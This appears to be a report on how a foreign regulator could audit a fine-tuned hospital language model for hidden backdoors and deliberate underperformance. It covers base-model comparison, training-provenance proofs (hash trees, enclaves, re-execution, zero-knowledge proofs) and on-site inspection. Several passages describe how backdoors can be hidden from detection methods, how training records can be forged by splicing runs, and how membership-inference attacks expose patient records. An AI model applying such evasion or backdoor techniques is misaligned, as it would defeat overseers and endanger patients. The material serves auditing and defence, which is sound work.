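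But the adapter's reports need checking. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify these models reliably. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from the two models, but also in 15.8% of answers from models that didn't underperform deliberately. On nine models that answered harmful requests in cipher, it led to the right diagnosis in 57.8% of runs, though its reports never mentioned the cipher.

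These success rates make the methods look more useful to a regulator than they would be, because the agent in *AuditBench* makes ten guesses about a model that always has a hidden behavior. A regulator does not know whether the hospital model has one, and would have to investigate ten guesses that might all be wrong.

### Were the test models too easy?

Researchers usually create a test model by training it on thousands of examples of one conspicuous thing. Minder and colleagues argue that this makes the traces of fine-tuning unrealistically strong, because a model trained only on examples about cakes can reduce its error by always favouring cakes. They tested this by taking the direction in which fine-tuning had shifted the model's activity and resetting the activity along it to the base model's values. Error on the fine-tuning data rose, and in two of three models error on general text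 fell, as expected if the shift were a form of overfitting.

Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces, and did so significantly with just one unrelated document for every ten on the subject. When the amounts were equal, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. General chat training left few or no traces. Kocher and colleagues' token count held up better, and still beat the activity method when two-thirds of the data was unrelated.

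In a later study, *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the military came up, and matched how strongly each group of models showed its quirk. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data had mixed effects in eight comparisons with a tool that describes internal activity in words, lowering the tool's accuracy twice, raising it twice and making little difference four times.

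The way a model acquired its quirk mattered more. The tool's accuracy averaged 41.1% on models trained directly and 16.3% on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. A deceptive host could easily use imitation to make a backdoor harder to read. An honest hospital might also train on text written by another model, to avoid using real letters.

Training a hospital model mostly on discharge letters will probably leave strong traces of those letters, which the regulator already knows about. The regulator would have to distinguish these from the traces of a backdoor in 1% of the examples. One remedy is to compare the model with other fine-tuned models as well as with the base. Bulut used clean models trained on similar tasks to show which changes were routine, and the regulator could train such models on country B's own letters.

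Petrowitsch and colleagues show why such controls matter. For each of five backdoors, they trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. For some of the backdoors, one of their weight-based methods ranked the trigger first or second among all tokens, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control. The high rank showed only that the model had learned to recognize the phrase, and a ward code that appears in every letter could rank just as high.

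They also tried to evade each kind of method. When they penalised the model during training for favouring the backdoor's words on ordinary text, comparisons of outputs and internal activity missed the backdoor, but the weight methods still found it. Reordering the units inside a layer, or training only certain parts of the model, hid it from the weight methods but not from the others. No single method worked against all of these tricks, so the regulator should use at least one of each kind. Reordering might be detectable because it would make the weight difference far larger than ordinary fine-tuning does, but training only certain parts would not produce such a large difference.

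Model size looks like less of a problem. Published tests cover models with up to 70 billion weights, and introspection adapters were more accurate on larger models, rising from 37.7% on one with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% on one with 14 billion. There is less evidence on long training. Minder and colleagues found that fewer training examples left weaker traces, so a long run on one subject should be easier to recognise than a short one. But when Szablewski and colleagues spread a quirk through a developer's full-scale training stage, the resulting models were usually among their least readable.

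Comparing the fine-tuned model with its original can reveal a hidden effect that thousands of test questions would miss, but it cannot show that there is none. Theoretical work cited by Petrowitsch and colleagues shows that some backdoors can in principle be undetectable.

### The same comparison exposes the training data

When Minder and colleagues exaggerated the shift in a model's activity, the model produced text that closely resembled its fine-tuning data in subject and format. The hospital model might produce something like a discharge letter. If the model had memorised a real one, the text could reveal a patient's history to the auditor.

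The base model also helps anyone who wants to know whether a particular record was in the training set. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that runs the record once through each model and compares the probabilities they assign to its words. The attack focuses on words that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly, because both models usually do well on the rest. On GPT-2, it identified 66.3% of training passages while wrongly flagging 1% of others, compared with 17.5% for an earlier method. Confirming that a note was in a psychiatric ward's training set would reveal where the patient had been treated.

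Adapters leak in the same way, although they contain few numbers. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) found that using the base model as a reference strengthened attacks on them. Even with cautious training settings, a training record was rated more likely to be training data than an outside record about 78% of the time. *WARP* (2026) uses the original and fine-tuned weights, along with sample texts from the same source, to estimate what proportion of the fine-tuning data came from each subject area. A regulator could use such an estimate to check a claim that the group had trained only on discharge letters, but a bank might regard such proportions as a trade secret.

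It is hard to permit the audit and forbid the attack, because both involve searching for specific text that fine-tuning made more likely. An auditor who discovers that the model produces a drug's brand name after a trigger phrase has made much the same kind of finding as an attacker who discovers that it produces a diagnosis after a patient's name.

### Releasing only a score

The group could run the comparison in country A and release only a single score. If the regulator distrusts the group's staff, the comparison could run inside an enclave. The score would reveal very little about any patient, but the regulator could not tell from it alone whether a finding was real or a false alarm.

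Suppose that one in 100 hosts plants something harmful, and that the comparison performs as well as the best version of Egler and colleagues' agent, with 56.2% detection and a 1% false alarm rate. Among 10,000 models, it would flag about 56 of the 100 harmful ones and 99 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 36% of the flagged models would be harmful. An auditor who could read the evidence might dismiss many of the false alarms in minutes, for example if a suspicious phrase turned out to be a ward code. With only the score, the regulator must either reject all the flagged hosts, most of them innocent, or ignore the flags. A pass is also weak evidence, since it lowers the chance that a model is harmful only from 1% to about 0.45%.

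The group could release a little more than a score. It might agree with the regulator on a list of harmless words, such as registered medicines, manufacturers and clinical terms, and let the enclave report any of them that fine-tuning had made unusually likely. This would reveal a preference for one company's drug without releasing patients' names, but it would miss a trigger made of ordinary words that weren't on the list. Someone cleared to see patient data could review the remaining words in country A, much as results from health data environments are checked before release.

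The person or model interpreting the evidence also has to work inside the closed environment. Egler and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model that a hospital could run itself, was worse than Claude Sonnet 4 at uncovering attacks. In Bulut's experiment, an open-weight model used as the reader flagged none of the 47 backdoored models. Newer open-weight models may do better, but before relying on one, the regulator would have to test it on models with known backdoors.

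A large advantage of working inside is that an automated auditor could read training data that the regulator may not see. It could search the letters for odd phrases, try those phrases on the model and release only its rating. Egler and colleagues' results suggest that this would catch far more than questions alone. But a deceptive group could show the auditor a clean set of letters and hide the poisoned ones, so the rating is only useful if the regulator can also establish that the group trained the model on the letters the auditor saw.

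## Proving how a model was fine-tuned without revealing the data

The regulator in country B needs a way to tie the hospital group's letters to its weights. Researchers working on this problem try to prove that the final weights came from training a specific base model on a specific dataset with a specific recipe. The recipe is everything else that affects the result, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the adapter's size and position, and the random numbers that set the order of the examples.

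*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) defines the statement to be proved using fingerprints of the base weights, the dataset, the recipe and the final weights. The host has to prove that it knows a sequence of batches from the fingerprinted dataset that turns the base weights into the final ones under the fingerprinted recipe. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a complete proof would rule out training on anything else, which is the "nothing else" part of the claim about origin.

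### A hash tree for the patient records

To commit itself to a dataset without showing it, the group can build a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. It hashes every letter separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. For four letters,

root = H( H(H(*a*) ‖ H(*b*)) ‖ H(H(*c*) ‖ H(*d*)) ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Changing a comma in any letter changes the root. The group publishes the root, which is typically 32 bytes long, and keeps the letters.

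An auditor who is allowed to see letter *c* can check whether it was in the dataset. The group supplies the letter with H(*d*) and H(H(*a*) ‖ H(*b*)), and the auditor recomputes the root and compares. For a million letters, the group would supply only 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes.

A hash hides a record only if nobody can guess it. Discharge letters follow templates, so someone who knew a patient's name and admission date could hash likely versions until one matched a hash the group had revealed. Adding a long random number to each letter before hashing prevents this. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) protects its records of training steps in the same way, with 256 random bits each.

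The group has to commit to the root before training starts, because otherwise it could leave out letters it wants to hide. Akgül and colleagues suggest that a notary record the fingerprints of the data, base model and recipe in advance. A group that has already trained its model can't do this, and if it kept no intermediate weights or random seeds, it would have to fine-tune the model again.

### Training inside an enclave

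The least computationally demanding way to prove how a model was fine-tuned without revealing the data is to train it inside a secure enclave and have the hardware sign a record of what went in and what came out. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built such a system with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 GPU.

Datasets too large for an enclave's memory stay on an ordinary disk, which the host controls, and the training program fetches records as it needs them. The system hashes each record as the enclave reads it. If it hashed the whole file only at the start, the host could alter the file between the check and the training.

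Training programs usually read records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would come out differently each time. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which turns each record into a large number and multiplies all the numbers together:

*M* = ∏ *h*(*dᵢ* ‖ *i*) mod *q*,

where *dᵢ* is the record, *i* its position in the dataset and *q* a very large prime. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so neither does the order of reading. Including *i* stops the host from handing over record 7 when the program asks for record 9. A record that the program reads twice counts twice, so three full passes give the cube of the one-pass value.

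When training ends, the hardware signs a statement containing the hashes of the base model, the training settings, the dataset and the tuned model. The system can sign similar statements about cleaning a dataset, testing a model and answering a question. Because neighbouring statements share hashes, a regulator could follow a chain from the original letters to the cleaned dataset, the tuned model, its test score and an answer a doctor received.

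Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned three models with LoRA on about 52,000 instructions stored on disk. The table compares training times in an enclave, with and without fingerprinting.

| Model | Without fingerprinting | With fingerprinting | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 minutes | 261.7 minutes | 1.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 361.8 minutes | 369.6 minutes | 2.1% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 168.2 minutes | 170.5 minutes | 1.4% |

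The paper gives the extra time for Phi-4-Mini as 2.27%, which does not match the times it reports. Loading the whole dataset into the enclave's memory reduced the extra time to 0.2% or less. None of these figures includes the slowdown from the enclave itself.

Chantasantitam and colleagues put the overhead for common operations at under 11%, which is a little too low. With fingerprinting, an exam-style test of Llama and a 50-question chat session each took about 13% longer. The paper divides the extra time by the total time with fingerprinting, which gives just over 11%. Preparing a dataset took 60% longer, because fingerprinting adds about 2.4 milliseconds per record whatever the operation, and preparing a record otherwise takes only about 4 milliseconds. Fine-tuning takes 200 to 380 milliseconds per record, so the added time is negligible there.

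At that rate, fingerprinting a million discharge letters would add 40 minutes to each pass through the data. The bigger obstacle is the size of the hospital model. The prototype assumes that the weights fit on a single GPU (94 gigabytes in this case) and does not yet support training across several machines.

The signed statement is also reliable only if the chips are secure. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols, but they assumed trustworthy hardware and excluded physical attacks. A group that owns the machine could therefore still forge the training record.

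### Repeating parts of the training run

An auditor can check a training run without trusting the host's chips by repeating part of it elsewhere. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a method for this called proof-of-learning. The trainer saves copies of the model partway through training, called checkpoints, and logs the data used between them. The verifier restarts from one checkpoint, trains on the logged data and checks whether it reaches the next one. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit applied the idea to agreements between states, with chips that keep secure logs for comparison. The same year, Choi and colleagues asked how a trainer could prove which data it had used.

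*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adopts two requirements from Choi's work. Repeating the declared run has to produce the declared results (faithfulness), and nobody should be able to produce such a declaration without doing the run (uniqueness). Uniqueness is harder to establish. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that forged proof-of-learning logs with less work than honest training takes.

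Xia and colleagues adapted re-execution to LoRA fine-tuning. The host hashes a record of every step and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. Each checkpoint must contain the adapter, the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the current position in the data, because the next step depends on all of these. When training ends, the host seals the whole log under a final set of hashes. The auditor then draws the steps to check, using random numbers that the host could not have known before sealing the log. If the host saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and the auditor draws step 148, the auditor restores the checkpoint from step 100 and repeats 48 steps.

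LoRA makes the checkpoints much smaller. Suppose the hospital's adapter covers 320 blocks, with 262,000 numbers each. AdamW, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every number, so a checkpoint takes up about 1 gigabyte at four bytes per value. Training all 70 billion weights instead would make each checkpoint about 840 gigabytes.

An auditor can compare results exactly only if repeating the training steps reproduces them to the last digit. Xia and colleagues achieved this for 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. If the results match only approximately, the auditor has to allow some difference, and a cheat could hide changes within it. Nguyen and colleagues set that allowance by repeating parts of a run of their own, but their models had at most 500,000 weights. They also tried to detect cheating from statistics about each step, without repeating any steps. Fabricated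 runs that copied genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than honest ones, so only repeating the training could catch them.

In Xia and colleagues' scenario, a customer supplies the data, pays another company to do the training and wants to check that the company did the work. The auditor is allowed to see everything. In the hospital's case, whoever repeats the training sees patient records, so the work has to happen at a site that the group trusts to keep the letters secret and the regulator trusts to report honestly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but they were considering rival states and huge training runs. Checking one hospital adapter might take a single server inside country A, run by a body that both sides accept.

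### How much of the run to repeat

Suppose a share *f* of the segments between checkpoints is false and the auditor picks *k* segments at random. Each pick misses the false segments with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

With *f* = 1%, 100 picks give a 63% chance and 298 picks give 95%. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/*f* picks, which is another form of the rule for test questions. An auditor who never picks the same segment twice needs slightly fewer picks, about 258 for a 95% chance if 10 segments out of 1,000 are false.

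Checking segments at random is much less useful when only one is false. If a run has 1,000 segments and one is false, checking 100 different segments finds it 10% of the time, and checking 298 finds it 30% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to repeat 950 segments.

Cheating may require only one false segment. The group could train honestly on its letters for a while, separately train a model with a backdoor, and splice the second half of that run onto the first half of the honest one. Every segment after the splice would be a correct computation that starts from the wrong weights. Baker and colleagues conclude that random sampling is unlikely to catch this and recommend checking every segment with a test that needs little computation, such as whether the weights suddenly jumped.

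The two checks work well together because the group could avoid a visible jump only by spreading the change over many false segments, and random picks would then be likely to include at least one. If 100 of 1,000 segments were false, 30 random picks would include at least one of them 96% of the time.

Xia and colleagues also tried using the training log to repeat steps with unusual errors or unusually large weight changes more often. In 200-step runs on a 7-billion-weight model, they flagged 9 of the 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of the 15 steps the host had skipped. On a smaller model, audits took 49% and 67% less time than with even picking in two tests with altered learning rates, but 38% more time with skipped steps. They also set the number of picks knowing where the false steps were, which a regulator would not know. The host also writes the log, so it can make a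 false step look ordinary.

Some forgeries would survive even a complete repeat. The group could submit a training program that ignores the letters and copies finished weights hidden in the data file. Anyone who ran the program would get exactly the declared result. Baker and colleagues' remedy is to accept only programs with the structure of actual training:

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ), where *g*ᵢ = ∇*L*(*W*ᵢ, *X*ᵢ).

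Here *X*ᵢ is the batch of letters at step *i*, *g*ᵢ is the slope of the error on that batch, and *u* is a short update rule, perhaps under 10,000 characters of code. The auditor can replace the group's code for computing *g*ᵢ with its own and check that the results agree.

A group could also choose the data order or the adapter's starting values to steer training towards weights it had prepared. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues required verifiably random choices for both. They also tested whether each checkpoint had memorised the batches it had supposedly just seen, since models tend to memorise recent data best. Baker and colleagues consider these defences powerful but note that researchers have run few experiments and that someone may find new attacks.

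### Proofs that need no trusted chip or site

With a zero-knowledge proof, the group could do all the work on its own machines and send the regulator a file. The regulator could check the file without relying on a trusted chip, and nobody outside the group would need to see the letters.

The method turns training into equations between polynomials. Suppose the group claims that multiplying matrix *A* by matrix *B* gave *C*. The proof system encodes each matrix as a polynomial over a finite field, a set of whole numbers with wrap-around arithmetic, and restates the claim as such an equation. The group commits to the polynomials and then has to show that the equation holds at a random point. If the claim is false, the two sides are different polynomials, and different polynomials of degree *d* agree on at most *d*/|*F*| of the points, where |*F*| is the size of the field, around 2²⁵⁴. A false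 claim therefore has practically no chance of passing. The commitments keep the matrices hidden.

Exponentials and some other functions in a language model are not polynomials. For these, both sides use a public table of inputs and outputs, and the group proves that every pair it used is in the table.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the three parts of a LoRA step: the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions; the backward pass, which computes the gradients; and the update to the adapter. Akgül and colleagues also prove that each record belongs to the committed dataset and that the optimiser's running averages are correct. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how well the finished model scores on text that the auditor chooses, not how the model was trained.

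| System | Operations covered | Model size | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Forward pass, backward pass and update, for one example | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | The same, plus the optimiser, dataset membership and quotas, for one step | Not given | 17 seconds for a rank-8 adapter, 31 seconds for rank 16 | 0.2 seconds for the whole run |
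| Liang and colleagues | Forward pass and score only, on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights; 13 billion | 41 to 59 seconds; 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

These times are a large improvement. Liang and colleagues cite a 2024 system called Kaizen that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with only 10 million weights.

Proving times are still long for a full fine-tuning run. Liao and colleagues' slowest model, with 13 billion weights, took 803 seconds to prove per example, including commitments, on one A100 GPU. At that rate, proving one pass through 50,000 letters would take 465 days. The group could prove many steps at once, because it has all the intermediate weights by the time training ends, and 100 GPUs would cut the time to less than five days. But the hospital model is more than five times as large, and nobody has published such a proof for a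 model of that size.

Liao and colleagues' proof also covers less than the hospital would need. It applies to adapters on only one type of attention block, the value projections. The program picks the training examples before the proven operations begin, so a separate proof would have to show that the examples came from the group's hash tree.

Akgül and colleagues supply that link. In their private mode, the host proves that every record in a batch belongs to the tree without revealing which records it used, which adds about 6% to the proving time. The system then combines the proofs for individual steps into one. It combined 10,000 in under nine minutes on four GPUs, but generating that many proofs at 17 seconds each would take 47 hours. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in a fifth of a second.

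Those figures are hard to apply to the hospital group because the description of the experiments gives the batch size, 64 examples, but doesn't specify the base model. The times also can't be compared with those reported by Liao and colleagues.

Akgül and colleagues can also prove that training respected quotas. Each record is tagged with its source, licence and subject, and the proof shows that no category exceeded an agreed number of records in any pass through the data. In one simulation, an auditor confirmed that medical records made up no more than 5% of the training data without seeing any of them. The hospital group could agree to a quota of zero for billing notes, which would catch any that the data team had included by mistake, provided they were correctly tagged.

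Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the host has to round more coarsely than in ordinary training. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 2 to 3%. The proof covers only the rounded model, so it would not apply to a second copy that the group trained in normal arithmetic and gave to doctors.

### Proving a score instead of the training

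Liang and colleagues avoid having to prove thousands of training steps. The auditor first decides what to measure and what result would be acceptable, but chooses the test text only after the host has committed to its weights. The host then runs the model on that text and proves that the committed weights produced the claimed score. The amount of computation required does not depend on how long the model trained.

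The method supports the claim about behaviour but offers little evidence of origin, although the title calls it a proof of training. Like other tests, it would also miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Liang and colleagues warn that a certificate "should not be read as a broader guarantee" of safety or provenance.

An enclave test can serve the same purpose and keep the regulator's questions secret. To produce a proof, the host has to see the questions, so the regulator would need new ones for every version of the model. The advantage of a proof is that a host that owns the hardware cannot forge the result by attacking a chip. That could justify writing new questions each time if a deceptive group refuses to let its weights leave the building.

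The method can measure more than general accuracy. An unusually low error on one patient's record would suggest that the model had memorised it. The auditor could also compare errors between two groups of patients, or measure the probability the model assigns to refusing a harmful request. These tests all use text that the auditor supplies. Judging answers that the model writes freely would take more computation, because every new word requires another prediction.

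Liang and colleagues calculated the published times by measuring each type of operation separately, on made-up inputs of the right size, and adding up the results. The times are a reasonable estimate, but not yet a demonstration on a working model. Committing to the weights takes a further 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, which would be about two and a half hours for every new version of the hospital model.

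### What a valid proof leaves open

All these methods can show which data the group used, but none shows that the data was harmless. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude from their scope harmful data that the host has committed to. If the group mixed a few hundred backdoored letters into its dataset before building the hash tree, the training would still happen as declared, so an enclave would sign the training record, a repeat of the run would match and a zero-knowledge proof would pass.

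A commitment also does not guarantee that the contents are true. A letter that recommends ten times the correct dose can be hashed like any other letter. The tags that quotas rely on can also be false, so a proof that the dataset contains no billing notes shows only that no records are tagged as billing notes. The group could also have another model write the letters and label them as genuine.

The proof also applies only to one final set of weights. The group could train the model for another hour and deploy the result, and the earlier version's proof would still be valid. The regulator therefore has to check that the deployed model's fingerprint matches the final fingerprint in the proof. After each monthly retraining, the group needs a new proof, which can start from the last proven version instead of the base model.

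Even so, the commitment makes lying riskier. If doctors discover a backdoor two years later, a court in country A could order the group to produce the letters it used to compute the published root. The group could refuse or claim to have lost them, but it could not substitute a cleaner set.

### Automatic checks on the committed data

The group and the regulator could agree on a program that searches the committed letters for signs of trouble. It would run in an enclave or at the trusted site and release only a short result and the root of the hash tree. If the training record contains the same root, the regulator knows the program examined the letters the model was trained on.

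Baker and colleagues suggest several such checks. A program can compare word frequencies with what is normal for that kind of text, which might reveal that one manufacturer's drug appears far too often. An existing model can measure how predictable the text of each letter is, since an odd phrase or a hidden code would stand out. A more capable model can read the letters and look for specific problems, such as dangerous advice. The group can also trace a random sample of records to their source, for example by asking an outside clinic to confirm that it supplied them.

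The simpler checks should be fast enough. Chantasantitam and colleagues' enclave took under ten hours to fingerprint 74 million records and calculate statistics on them. Having a large model read every letter would take much more computing.

The checks are less reliable than the proofs that link them to the model. A content screen missed all the examples that Wang, Hu and colleagues built to weaken refusals. A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary phrase, and a program that flags every unusual letter will mostly flag letters about unusual patients. Baker and colleagues also point out that someone could tamper with the outside source before the data reaches the host.

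A group that knows exactly what the program looks for can prepare letters that pass. The regulator could keep part of the program secret by running it in an enclave, but then the group could not inspect that part for code that leaks patient records. One compromise is to fix the output format in advance. If the output is a pass or fail for each of ten checks, for example, even a malicious program could reveal only ten bits per run.

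Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs securely so that verifiers can examine them again with better methods. The hospital group could do the same with its letters. A host that got a poisoned dataset past this year's checks could still be caught by next year's, because verifiers could use the published root to confirm that they were examining the same letters.

No program can tell from a letter's text alone whether the patient received the dose it states. Someone would have to compare the letter with the ward's records. If a reviewer did this for 300 letters picked at random and found no discrepancies, the share of false letters would probably be below 1%, which could still mean almost 500 false letters in a dataset of 50,000.

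## On-premises audit and what financial inspections show about it

A reviewer who compares 300 discharge letters with the ward's records has to read both, and country A's law forbids sending either abroad. In an on-premises audit, the auditors therefore work in the hospital group's offices, mostly on its machines, and take home only conclusions that reveal nobody's medical history. Inspectors of banks, factories and laboratories have long worked this way. Auditors on site can also ask for a file that the host did not expect to show, which no enclave or proof lets them do.

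### Inside the data centre

The auditors first ask for a list of every model the group has fine-tuned, every training run and every version that doctors have used. They choose which ones to examine themselves, because the group would offer its best-documented model. A deceptive group could also leave a run off the list, so the auditors compare the list with records the group keeps for other reasons, such as GPU job logs, storage backups and software change tickets.

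Electricity bills won't expose a missing run, because fine-tuning takes too little computing. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. For a model with 70 billion weights, one pass through 50,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each would take 6 × 70 billion × 50 million, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A GPU that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in about 15 hours, and a server with eight of them in about two.

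The auditors next copy the model file from the server that answers doctors' questions, hash it, and load it on a machine they have set up themselves and disconnected from the network. They bring their own test questions, comparison software and copy of the base model. On site, they can combine methods that a remote auditor must use separately. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent caught far more attacks when it had every tool, including the training data, than when it could only ask the model questions.

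Auditors can learn things from interviews that are not in the files. They might ask the engineer who started the last training run where each folder of letters came from, then ask the colleague who copied the folders the same question. If only one mentions billing notes, the auditors know which files to open next. They would also ask who can change the model after approval, and ask doctors what it gets wrong. People will answer more freely if their managers are not in the room.

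The auditors write their report on a machine that stays in the building, and someone from the group checks the report for patient data before it leaves. The two sides must agree beforehand on what this reader may remove. Removing a name or an admission date is fair, but the audit would be worthless if the group could also delete a sentence about a tenfold overdose. One workable rule is that the group may black out passages but not reword them, the report gives the number of passages removed, and a judge or privacy authority in country A settles disputes.

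### Foreign visitors, cleared nationals and residents

Members of a team from country B's regulator have no career, pension or security clearance that depends on country A, so they are the hardest kind of auditor for the host to influence. They are also the easiest kind to fool, because they stay for a few weeks on dates the group knows in advance, may work through interpreters, and see the version of the model in use that month. They also need permission to be there. Under a law like China's Article 36, a team from a body with enforcement powers would probably need the state's approval before anyone could show it a file. A defence ministry would almost never let foreigners onto a classified network.

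The ministry could admit its own citizens who hold a security clearance. A clearance lets its holder see secrets and makes it a crime to repeat them. The government that granted the clearance can also withdraw it, so an auditor who upsets the ministry may lose other contracts that require one. A clearance also doesn't give its holder the right to inspect anything. Anthropic's facility clearance, for example, did not let it observe its own model in use. A foreign regulator that has to rely on cleared nationals should at least ask to choose them from a list and to have a body outside the ministry pay them.

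A resident reviewer works on site all year. It is the only one of the three arrangements that keeps up with monthly retraining, and it works best for a careless host. A resident would notice that the data team had overwritten a log or deployed last week's file, while the people involved still remembered what happened. But after years of working alongside the engineers, a resident may come to see problems as they do.

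The arrangements work better together. A resident can check every new version, and a visiting team can recheck some of the resident's approvals once or twice a year.

### What the auditors may touch

The agreement has to list what auditors can use, because general promises of access mean little. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers who sign it to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". But nobody has agreed on what is sufficient, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) point out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI. The paper uses three levels of access. AL1 is black-box access with basic documentation. AL2 adds partial access, such as token probabilities and the ability to fine-tune the model. AL3 is full white-box access, along with the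 training data and development records.

Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each type of access adds to various security risks. For each type of access, the table lists the risks they rated high and what auditors of the hospital model could do with it.

| Type of access | Risks rated high | Use in the hospital audit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Bypassing of safety controls | Measuring doses, refusals and other behaviour |
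| Reading weights and internal activity | Theft of the model, accidental exposure | Comparing the model with its base |
| Changing weights | Tampering, bypassing of safety controls, use for real-world harm, access that outlasts the audit | Seeing how easily further training removes refusals |
| Training data | Rebuilding of the model's capabilities, accidental exposure | Checking letters against ward records |
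| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Rescoring the group's own tests |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts the audit | Confirming which file the server loads |

Changing the weights is the most dangerous type of access, but the auditors need to change only a copy, which they can delete in front of a witness. Reading the letters carries a high risk of accidental exposure, and using a copy would not prevent it.

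The framework does not quite fit the hospital. It covers private evaluators of closed frontier models and leaves out government regulators, open models and specialised applications. Google supported the work, and developers' fears of losing their weights and methods shape much of it. But the hospital group's base weights are already public, and its main worry is patient privacy. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and based the ratings on workshops, published research and known incidents. They call the ratings indicative.

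Their security measures are still a useful checklist for a visit. They include a work environment that blocks exports, security screening of staff, a log of each session, and login credentials that expire automatically. One of their examples shows why sending copies to trusted people isn't enough. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

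Some of these measures work against the auditor. A group that reviews the session log sees the regulator's test questions. Hurel and colleagues make the developer alone responsible for every technical control. That is reasonable for a developer with valuable secrets, but it gives a deceptive host excuses. The software might need another week of security review, or the credentials might expire on the second day. The regulator should agree on the controls before the visit, and the group should keep the session log sealed unless someone suspects a leak.

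### Tests on secret subjects

AI evaluators have done much of their work with developers who want their models tested and give evaluators access to them. Hurel and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that its American counterpart signed voluntary testing agreements with developers. The American centre's later mandate includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. A voluntary agreement with a developer does not give evaluators access to the premises of a hospital or ministry that later fine-tunes the model.

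From 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, also tested Anthropic's Claude models in a Top Secret environment to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The agency's specialists could not share their questions, since a good question reveals what a bomb-maker needs to know. They later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter for dangerous conversations. Outsiders can therefore get useful results from a classified test if someone writes an unclassified version. But here the secrets belonged to the tester, and a defence ministry under audit has less reason to help write that version.

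Deeper access can make an evaluator less independent, even when no classified material is involved. When the non-profit METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it confidential information about how the model was trained. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition in the report so readers could take it into account.

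### Why American inspectors could not see Chinese audits

Financial regulators have a much longer history of inspection across borders. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors read a firm's work papers, the record of what its accountants checked and found, and judge whether the firm had enough evidence to approve the company's accounts. Congress gave the board the same powers over foreign firms, because otherwise a company could avoid scrutiny by hiring an auditor abroad.

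China refused to cooperate for more than a decade. In 2021, the PCAOB reported that Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing the work papers before inspectors could see them, and would allow access only under a cooperative agreement (Flook, *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*). More than 20 other foreign authorities had signed such agreements, some under similar laws, but negotiations with China never produced one that worked in practice.

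Congress changed the incentives in 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the Act, the PCAOB decides each year whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from inspecting audit firms "completely". If so, the SEC, the American securities regulator, requires companies that use the affected firms to disclose this in their annual reports. After three consecutive years, the SEC bans their shares from American exchanges and over-the-counter trading.

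The PCAOB made its first such finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) counted 15 affected audit firms. Those firms had more than 160 listed clients, together worth about $1.5 trillion, and the trading ban could have applied to them in 2024.

The Act penalizes large Chinese companies and their shareholders, which gave them a strong reason to want the Chinese government to compromise. It doesn't order China to do anything or fine the audit firms.

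### The 2022 agreement and the test in Hong Kong

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) sets out three of its terms. The PCAOB alone chooses the firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors see complete work papers and can keep the information they need. They can also interview anyone who worked on the audits and take their testimony.

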